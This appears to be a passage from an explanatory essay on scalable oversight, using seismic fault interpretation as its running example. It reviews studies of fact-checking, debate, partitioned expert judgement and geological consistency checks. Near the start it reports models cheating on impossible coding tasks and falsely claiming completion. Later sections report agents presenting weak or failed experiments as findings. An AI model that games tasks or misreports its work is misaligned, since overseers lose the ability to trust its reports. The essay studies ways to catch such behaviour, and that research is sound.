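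There is already evidence for some of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, and tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of attempts. Recchia and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued to a judge for a single answer, whether right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. There is also evidence of shared mistakes, since Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results from six AI judges when they accounted for the judges' tendency to err together.

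The rest is reasoning or prediction. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how many mistakes reviewers catch before and after a model trains on their approval, which would test the central claim. They acknowledge that many current mistakes are fairly easy to catch, but predict this will change as models take on work harder to check. The file name shows that strange mistakes are possible, but not that reviewers usually miss them. A strange mistake, such as a fault running in a perfect circle, might even be easier to notice.

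The argument applies much less to a fault-finding model that learns from synthetic images than to a language model that explains seismic images and trains on geologists' ratings of its explanations. The fault-finding model gets no reward for pleasing a reviewer, so its mistakes have no particular reason to be ones that geologists miss. But a company could still select for such mistakes if it tried several fault-finding models and kept the one whose maps its geologists liked best.

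### When AI help improves human judgement

If humans and AI make different mistakes, each can make up for the other's weaknesses. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried to use this in fact-checking. They collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in reply to users, and built an AI system that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The system judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

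The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The human raters, whom the team recruited online without testing their fact-checking skills, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences (about 15% of the total) where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The team raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest.

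This method cannot correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that people never saw about 125 of these because the AI had repeatedly given the same wrong verdict. Similarly, if a seismic model had learned to mistake inversion for thrusting, a geologist might never see its most consistent mistakes.

The team also tested which kind of AI help was best for people judging the 280 difficult sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work. The table compares their accuracy with that of people who had no help.

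| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No significant change |
| The AI's verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Opposing cases for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

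Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall, to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, they raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but they made more mistakes by following it when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

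Reading opposing cases gave a different result here than in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where it seemed to help people when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that their raters may have ignored the material. Debate between models develops the same idea further and needs to be tested separately.

When the team gave a new round of raters the quotations and took a majority vote, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided ratings from the first round. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the new raters could have taken part before. In a later round, individual raters working unaided were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them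 less accurate.

If practice affects specialists the same way, they might also gain little from AI help and lose something by seeing the AI's verdict. This is an inference, because the raters were practised members of the public and the correct answers were themselves the verdicts of other, high-quality human raters. But it is consistent with a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In those experiments, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, and better than either alone where people were better.

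### Answering before seeing the model's answer

In a blind-first review, the specialist interprets the data and records an answer before seeing the model's. The two answers are therefore independent at the start, so agreement between them is more informative.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a specialist is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If the specialist answers before seeing the model's answer, the two agree on 74% of the questions, and 2.7% of those shared answers are wrong. The other 26% need a closer look. Suppose instead that the specialist sees the model's answer first and gives way in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, equally often whether the model is right or wrong. They then agree on 87% of the questions, and 6.9% of those shared answers are wrong.

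| | Specialist answers first | Specialist sees the model's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74% | 87% |
| Wrong answers among those they agree on | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| Model's mistakes that the specialist challenges | 80% | 40% |

A company that measured only agreement would think the reviews had gone better when the specialist saw the model's answer first.

Some evidence suggests that this order helps. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to rely uncritically on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues mention a review that lists delaying the AI's answer as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias. But a first answer is not enough by itself. In both of their own experiments, everyone guessed before seeing anything from the model, and people still moved towards its wrong answers. Most of those guesses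 were little better than chance, so people had no strong reason to defend them. A geologist who had traced the faults and written down a sequence of rock movements would have much more to compare with the model's map.

That geologist might also defend their own mistake. Two of Rankey and Mitchell's experts changed nothing when new data arrived, and a specialist with a finished interpretation could just as easily dismiss a correct model. Blind-first review therefore removes the risk that specialists anchor to the model's interpretation but adds the risk that they anchor to their own. If the specialist and the model disagree, the company could ask a second specialist to compare both interpretations without knowing which came from the model.

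Reviewing a finished answer is much faster than producing an independent one, and it can raise a possibility the specialist would not have considered, such as inversion in an image that looks like simple thrusting. It should also work reasonably well for mistakes that anyone can recognise once they look in the right place. An independent answer is worth more for judgements about how the rocks formed, where a neat account can hide a wrong idea. A company could have specialists answer a random sample of questions without seeing the model's answers and review the rest as usual, then compare how often they disagree with the model under each method. Much less frequent disagreement in ordinary review would suggest that people were deferring to the model.

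### Work that only a few people can judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), specialists reviewed AI agents' answers to research questions they had already spent months answering themselves. The questions came from two unpublished papers the specialists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The agents could not look up the specialists' findings. The specialists then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

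The original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One author rated their confidence in the verdict at 4 out of 5, and the other at 5. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

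Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as judges partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. The original authors knew far more about the question than a typical reviewer, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the AI's papers were too poor for either to have changed the result.

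The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for criticism, and in dozens of rounds the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews also raised many of the objections that the original authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This is some evidence that the faults were not of the hidden kind that Bowkis and colleagues predict.

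Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

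In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have found it interesting and missed the mistake, but someone who had run similar experiments would know to check the limit.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

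Epoch's scores measure how well the models meet one organisation's expectations, and another employer might care less about the style of a chart. The choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, so the average leaves out a success.

Expert judgement is easier to check when a task also produces a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", but anyone could compare the claims with the measured result. In the studies by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch, the experts' verdict was the main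 evidence, so nobody can say how many mistakes the experts missed.

Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invited other specialists to judge the agents' work, but are withholding one agent-written paper and its detailed logs until the original paper is public. Careful grading took experts days, so the study covered only two papers.

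## Making scarce expert time go further

Reviewing an AI's work carefully can take a specialist days, and AI also gives scientists more ideas to test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

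Checking also uses up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its outputs. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Hall notes that the team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu also told Gamble (2026) that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing.

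Scientists seem to check most where the work is hardest. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

One way to save expert time is to fine-tune a model on a few expert labels, as in the North Sea fault experiment. Other methods ask specialists for smaller or fewer judgements. These work best if specialists agree on the small judgements, but in some fields specialists may disagree about those too.

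### Asking specialists only to rule answers out

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that no single specialist can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues use judgements like this to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

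Suppose each question has K options, and each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is the answer. A "yes" gives the organiser the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Because the organiser picks at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

The organiser then looks at the questions that got a "no" and counts how often the model had chosen the ruled-out option. Call this share h. If specialists make no mistakes, they never rule out a right answer, and they rule out a model's wrong answer one time in K − 1. For a model with accuracy A,

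h = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)h

With four options and h = 0.10, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of the model's answers that specialists did not rule out. Here q = 1 − h = 0.90, which gives the same result, 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70.

A ruled-out option carries less information than a right answer, so the organiser needs n(1 + (K − 2)/A) of them to match the precision of n ordinary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. With four options and a 70% accurate model, that is 3.9 ruled-out options for each ordinary label. With 16 options and a 20% accurate model, it is 71. The method therefore helps only if ruling out an option is much quicker for an expert than finding the answer, or if nobody can find the answer.

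Yin and colleagues tested the formula on several benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the model scored 78.0% when checked against all the available answers. Three runs, each using 300 ruled-out options, gave an average estimate of 77.0%, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 300 ordinary labels. Combining ordinary labels with a larger number of ruled-out options gave an estimate of 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The team also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agent designs, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

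In these tests, the team generated the ruled-out options from known answers instead of asking specialists, so every option was ruled out correctly. The tests support the mathematics but do not show how well the method works with people who make mistakes.

Suppose specialists reject the true answer in 5% of their rulings. With four options, this would happen if specialists failed to recognise an answer from their own field about 16% of the time. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then for a model that is right 70% of the time

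h = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.13

and the estimate falls to 1 − 3 × 0.13, or 61%. The result also depends on which questions the specialists get wrong.

| Where the wrong rulings fall | h | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 0.100 | 70% |
| Evenly across all questions | 0.130 | 61% |
| Only on questions the model gets right | 0.150 | 55% |
| Only on questions the model gets wrong | 0.083 | 75% |

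In the last row, the specialists and the model find the same questions difficult, and the model looks better than it is. An organiser who knew that a share e of the rulings were wrong, and that the errors were spread evenly, could correct the estimate with A = (estimate − e)/(1 − Ke). Here that gives (0.61 − 0.05)/0.80 = 0.70. But the organiser would need some questions with known answers to measure e.

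Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap. All three problems could arise in geology. Most of the inversion specialists in the 2007 experiment failed to draw inversion, though some might have thought of it if they had been asked "Is this inversion?" An inverted fault has undergone both stretching and compression, so specialists in either could reasonably claim it as part of their field.

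### Judging a debate between two models

A person who cannot find the flaw in a long answer may recognise it when someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models defend different answers, each attacks the other's argument, and a judge decides which is right. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

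Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 non-specialists. The team wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. In the main debate condition, each person chose a statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one statement, true or false. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

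The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been a return to a more typical score. However, people who read debates before a group discussion also improved, from 52% to 63%, although this gain was not significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single model.

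Carro and colleagues also combined people's judgements. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A company might therefore get as much from specialists who judge separately as from specialists who meet.

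Full debates may also be longer than necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge other models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic said whether it agreed with each answer and why. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

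A critic can often make a small, checkable claim about a program, such as naming an input that makes it fail. Similarly, a model arguing that a seismic image shows inversion could point out that a layer lies above its original level in one place and below it in another, which Bond regards as evidence that the structure inverted. A specialist could check this much faster than interpret the whole image. But specialists who match the layers differently across the disturbed zone may also disagree about which side won the debate.

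These experiments do not show how debate would work in that situation, because their questions had known answers and their judges were members of the public or AI models. A specialist would understand the arguments better but might already favour one interpretation, and reviewers tend to look for evidence that confirms what they believe.

### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models work out together which of them is right, whereas debaters have to defend their side even after hearing a better argument. After each exchange, the models look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

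The team tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where two models had disagreed and one was right. The judges were weaker AI models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution was much better than debate, but always accepting the stronger model's answer would have been slightly better still. The judges also mostly deferred to the models. Where Jiang and colleagues report the figures, one judge accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models settled on the right answer.

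Sometimes the two models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time before it discussed them with GPT-4o. After the discussions, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer. With stronger AI judges, debate did better than disagreement resolution by about three percentage points, so the result with weak judges may not carry over to specialists, who know far more.

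Disagreement between specialists would hardly affect this method, because it relies so little on a judge. A company could make better use of specialists by showing them the point where the models disagree instead of the answer they agree on. For example, two models' fault maps might differ only where one fault meets another. A specialist could spend an hour on that junction instead of a day on the whole map. If specialists also disagreed about the junction, the company would at least know where a borehole would be most useful.

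### Splitting an answer into parts

Another approach divides a long answer into steps that people can judge one at a time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge might then need to read. One model writes out every step of a calculation, a second model points to a single step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit of s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (ones and zeros). For a million operations, that is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it.

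The proof requires every step to have a definite answer that the judge can read off without error. Logical operations meet this requirement, but geological judgements often do not. If an interpretation depends on ten steps all being right, and a specialist judges each step correctly 95% of the time, the chance of judging all ten correctly is about 60%, assuming independent errors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rejecting arguments that depend too much on any one part. Suppose a model's argument for a claim is that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. If the model cites 66 supporting papers, a critic doesn't need to check them all. If most papers were against the claim, at most 49 could support it, so at least 17 of the 66 would be false examples. A critic who checked one of the 66 at random would have about a one in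 four chance of finding a false example, and about a 95% chance after checking ten.

If the model lists only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the claim, one false example overturns the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the critic can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the model loses. They think people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements but fails if one of them is wrong.

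This rule would help if specialists made scattered mistakes about the parts. A claim with 66 supporting papers would still have a majority if 16 turned out not to support it. The rule gives less protection against a shared mistake, because one false assumption could affect dozens of papers. The proof also assumes that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question. If two specialists would answer differently, the outcome could depend on which one the company asked.

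Splitting a judgement among specialists may also discard useful information. The parts of a geological interpretation have to fit together, and experts who checked whether their proposed structure could have evolved were more often right. If one specialist judged the direction of a fault, another its movement and a third how the layers matched, each judgement might look reasonable even though the combination was impossible, so someone would still need to check the whole interpretation.

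### Sending experts only the contested cases

A company can also have two models, or two junior geologists, answer every question and send specialists only the cases where the two answers differ, much as Benkert and colleagues did with seismic sections. This can save specialists a lot of time, but they never see the cases where both models make the same mistake.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The table compares two models whose mistakes are independent with two that make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same data.

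| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Models disagree, so a specialist decides | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Final accuracy if specialists are always right | 99% | 94% |
| Final accuracy if specialists are right 80% of the time | 95% | 92% |
| Final accuracy if specialists are right half the time | 90% | 90% |

The models with shared mistakes leave six times as many errors undetected, but a company might think they were the better pair because they send fewer than half as many cases to specialists. The last row shows that if the contested cases are too difficult for specialists, their work adds nothing to the accuracy of a single model.

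Discussion between similar models can make the problem worse by removing disagreements before a specialist sees them. Carro and colleagues put AI judges on panels of seven and instructed some to begin with mistaken beliefs. On panels of only Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. A company that uses disagreement between models to choose cases for specialists should still record each model's answer before any discussion.

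People's confidence could also help decide which judgements to send to specialists. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read debates were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Sending specialists only the judgements below that threshold would cut their work by 28%, but a quarter of the judgements they never saw would be wrong.

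Selecting cases for specialist review by disagreement could fail with people too. If two interpreters had been chosen at random from those who gave a classifiable answer for the 2007 seismic image, they would have been about one and a half times as likely to agree on thrusting as on the correct answer, inversion. Because they agreed, the image would not have gone to a specialist.

A company can look for shared mistakes by also sending specialists a random sample of the cases where the models agree. In the example with shared mistakes, about 6.5% of the agreed answers are wrong, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one wrong answer. The specialists would find it only if they did not make the same mistake.

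### Are smaller questions easier to settle?

Supporters of these methods can reply that specialists may disagree about a whole interpretation but agree about its parts. Elasky and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their judges improved when a critic gave them specific claims to check. But those judges were AI models working on code and logic puzzles, where a claim is either true or false.

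Some of the geological evidence supports the reply. In 2007, participants agreed more about where the fault's main segments lay than about how the rocks had moved. The geologists who matched layers between boreholes, one small decision at a time, recognised inversion more often than those who saw the whole image, although the two groups differed in other ways. The British Geological Survey panel also agreed on the likely errors for most types of boundary when asked precise questions.

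Other evidence suggests that small questions are not always easy to judge. Whether a mark on an image is a fault is a very small geological question, yet the geophysicist who labelled the North Sea survey was usually uncertain. At Gullfaks, much of the students' disagreement was about how a single fault branched. Small judgements can also depend on one another. For example, the movement that students drew on a fault varied with the direction they thought it sloped.

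Together, these results suggest that a smaller question, such as whether a band stops at a certain point, is easier than the whole question when people can settle it by looking. It may be no easier when the answer depends on the interpreter's idea of the whole structure. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared how similar groups of specialists did on the whole question and on its parts.

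Researchers could use a synthetic seismic image to test whether splitting an interpretation into smaller questions helps specialists. They could randomly assign some specialists to interpret the whole image and others to answer separate questions about its layers and faults, then compare how often the members of each group agreed and how often they were right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) proposes a design that would not suit this test, because it uses tasks at which specialists succeed.

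## Checks that do not rest on an expert's opinion

A few measurements can show that some geological interpretations are impossible. A geologist can check whether the rock layers in a drawing could once have lain flat, calculate the data the drawing implies and compare them with the real data, or drill to see whether the rock matches. These tests work the same way whether the drawing came from a student, a leading expert or an AI model.

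### Putting the layers back

Sediment usually settles in roughly flat, continuous sheets, which later movements fold and break. If a drawing of the layers is correct, undoing those movements on paper, a process called restoration, should therefore produce continuous sheets again. Geologists use the term "balanced section" for a drawing that passes this test.

The simplest version compares the lengths of rock layers. Dahlstrom (1969), in *Balanced cross sections*, reasoned that if folding changes neither the volume of the rock nor the thickness of a layer, the layer's length in the section must stay the same. The geologist picks two reference lines, one on each side of the structure, where the layers have not slipped over one another, and checks that every layer has the same length between them.

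Suppose the lines are 20 kilometres apart, and compression has folded three layers and pushed one side over the other along a fault. The geologist measures the length of each layer along its curves.

| Layer | Left of the fault (km) | Right of the fault (km) | Total (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 14.0 | 9.0 | 23.0 |
| Middle | 13.5 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Bottom | 12.0 | 8.6 | 20.6 |

The top two layers are about 23 kilometres long when laid flat, so compression shortened them by about 3 kilometres, or 13%. The bottom layer is 2.4 kilometres too short to have lain beneath them, so something in the drawing is wrong or missing.

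The geologist could redraw the fault so that the broken ends of the bottom layer overlap by another 2.4 kilometres, or leave the lines alone and add a detachment, a surface along which the upper layers slid over the bottom one. With a detachment, the bottom layer could have shortened somewhere outside the reference lines, an exception Dahlstrom allows. Both repairs satisfy the length test, although they describe different structures.

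Dahlstrom adds that only certain structures occur in a given geological setting, which rules out more drawings. He claims only that a section that meets both restrictions often has a "better-than-normal chance of being right".

### When the assumptions of restoration fail

A correct drawing can fail the test if the rock did not deform as the test assumes. Boyer (2014), in *Rethinking Cross-Section Balancing*, points out that rock often loses volume as it deforms, because pressure dissolves or compacts it. If a 23-kilometre layer lost 5% of its length this way, an accurate drawing would come out more than a kilometre short, and a geologist who trusted the test would wrongly change it.

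A flat section also cannot show rock that moved in or out of the page. Hatcher and Geiser (2006), in *Problems Inherent with 2D Balanced Cross Sections*, think it is probably safe to ignore such movement in straight stretches of mountain belts, such as the Zagros, but see problems in curved ones, such as the Jura. The original shape of the layers matters too, since sediment often settles in a wedge. *The effects of initial wedge taper on area balancing restoration* cites a 2013 estimate by Allmendinger and Judge that uncertainty about the wedge's thickness and shape accounts for 60–70% of the total error in calculations of shortening.

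People can also make a restoration look better than it is. According to *Evaluating a 2-D Structural Restoration* (2016), nearly every restoration based on real data leaves gaps and overlaps between blocks, and most geologists remove the small ones "cosmetically" before publishing. The paper recommends publishing a table of layer lengths and areas so readers can see how well the section balances.

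Geologists also use balancing to predict what they cannot see. In 1910 Rollin Chamberlin estimated how deep a detachment lay beneath part of the Appalachians. The reasoning is that rock squeezed sideways has to go up, so

depth of the detachment = area of rock raised above its original level / shortening

If compression raised 12 square kilometres of rock in the cross-section and shortened it by 3 kilometres, the detachment was 4 kilometres below the original surface. If the shortening was 2 kilometres, the detachment was 6 kilometres below it. *Structural balancing at the start of the 21st century* (2012) reports that later data proved Chamberlin's prediction wrong, although geologists still use the same methods.

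In *Why style matters*, Butler, Bond and Watkins (2016) nevertheless consider restoration the best test of whether an interpretation is internally consistent. They mainly criticise the idealised models that geologists use alongside it, which relate a fold's shape to that of the fault beneath it by exact rules. Real layers vary too much for those rules to hold, and drilling commonly shows that predictions based on them are wrong.

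### Calculating the data an interpretation would produce

Forward modelling starts with a proposed rock structure and calculates the measurements it should have produced. If these differ from the real measurements by more than the likely measurement error, the interpretation or the calculation is wrong. Developers use similar calculations to make synthetic training images, but here the aim is to test a specific interpretation of real rock.

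Suppose an interpretation includes a layer 1.5 kilometres thick, through which sound travels at 3 kilometres per second. The echoes from its top and bottom should arrive 2 × 1.5/3 = 1 second apart. If the real gap is 1.3 seconds, the thickness, the speed or both must be wrong. But if the real gap is 1 second, a layer 2 kilometres thick with a sound speed of 4 kilometres per second fits equally well.

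A nearby well might establish how fast seismic waves travel through the rock. Without one, the people who process the data have to assume a speed, and Butler and colleagues note that this assumption depends partly on a geological interpretation. The interpretation can therefore influence the image that geologists later use to test it.

### Ranking written interpretations by water levels

Geologists often describe their ideas in words, but forward modelling needs numbers. *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (Rashid and O'Malley, 2026) presents a system that tests written descriptions against hydraulic head, the level to which underground water rises in a well. Head depends on how easily water flows through the surrounding rock, so different geologic structures can produce different patterns of head.

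The system has four steps:

1. An image generator in ChatGPT turns each description into 1,600 grey pictures, in which lighter areas represent rock that water passes through more easily.
2. A neural network learns the patterns in those pictures. Each description has its own network.
3. A second network uses the measured heads to choose a map from the patterns that the description allows.
4. A flow simulation calculates the heads that this map would produce, and the system compares them with the measured ones.

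For a test with known answers, Rashid and O'Malley took 595 maps from slices of a published model of the Johansen Formation, a possible site for storing carbon dioxide off Norway. They calculated the heads at 250 points on each map and added 1% noise. They also wrote three descriptions. "Precise & Accurate" gave four curved layers and their relative thicknesses, "Accurate" gave three curved layers without thicknesses, and "Mismatched" gave five horizontal layers.

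Over all 595 maps, the system ranked the descriptions in the expected order. Individual maps were less clear.

| Comparison | How often the first description fitted better |
|---|---|
| Precise & Accurate against Accurate | 58.5% |
| Precise & Accurate against Mismatched | 82.5% |
| Accurate against Mismatched | 65.5% |

A geologist with one real site has only one case to judge. If the benchmark's rates applied there, the best description would do worse than the simplified one about four times in ten, and worse than the mismatched one about one time in six. On one test map, the Accurate and Mismatched descriptions gave nearly the same typical head errors, 15 and 16 centimetres, although one reproduced the tilt of the layers and the other showed them as flat.

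The benchmark was also easier than a real site in some ways. Rashid and O'Malley wrote the descriptions knowing what the reference maps looked like, and the system's flow equations matched the ones that had produced the data. Real water may not follow a simplified two-dimensional simulation so closely, and few sites have 250 measurement points.

The next test used a real site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the United States stores radioactive waste in salt 655 metres underground. If someone accidentally drilled into the waste, groundwater would most likely carry radioactivity away through the Culebra Dolomite, a layer of rock above the salt. The plant's 1996 licence application treated this layer as sealed off from the surface. Later monitoring showed that water levels in the layer were rising and responding to rainstorms, so scientists revised their account.

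Using heads from 32 wells, the system ranked the revised account above the original. The revised account's error was about 3.8 metres, compared with 4.3 for the original, or 7.6 and 8.6 times the assumed measurement noise of half a metre. The heads spanned only 28 metres, so neither account fitted well. Rashid and O'Malley repeated the ranking with 99 slightly altered copies of the data and got the same order, but they acknowledge that these are not 99 independent tests.

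The test also left out much of what the two accounts disagree about. The instructions for the image generator were almost identical, except that the revised version specified branching channels of more permeable rock. The simulation assumed steady flow, so it could not test whether water levels respond to rain. The result therefore supports the revised account's claim about the channels more directly than its claim about how rain reaches the layer.

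Rashid and O'Malley note that one candidate will have the smallest error even if every candidate leaves out something important. They also used the same heads to choose and score each map, and they suggest testing predictions against heads withheld from the system. Rewording a description might change the ranking, but they did not measure by how much.

### Checking rock types against well logs

After drilling a hole, a crew can lower instruments that record properties such as density, natural radioactivity and electrical resistance at each depth. This record, called a well log, helps geologists work out the rock type without bringing all the rock to the surface. But different rocks can give the same readings, so a single reading may not identify the rock.

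*GeoDecider* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that labels the rock at each depth of a well and checks the labels against the well log. A simple model first labels the whole well. Where no rock type scores clearly higher than the others, the system passes the surrounding interval to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, along with trends in the readings, similar cases from other wells, earlier labels from the same well and written geological guidance. DeepSeek-R1 analyses the interval from three viewpoints, and the system reconciles the answers.

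The final checks test whether several measurements change when the label changes, whether a plausible boundary supports any isolated label, and whether the readings fit the proposed rock. The system changes a label at this stage only if it can identify evidence for the change.

Tao and colleagues tested this on four public data sets. They counted isolated labels (those that differ from all their neighbours) and measured accuracy with the F1 score. This score is 1 when perfect and falls when a system misses a rock type or reports it where it is absent.

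| Data set | Isolated labels without final checks | Isolated labels with final checks | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.774 | 0.780 |
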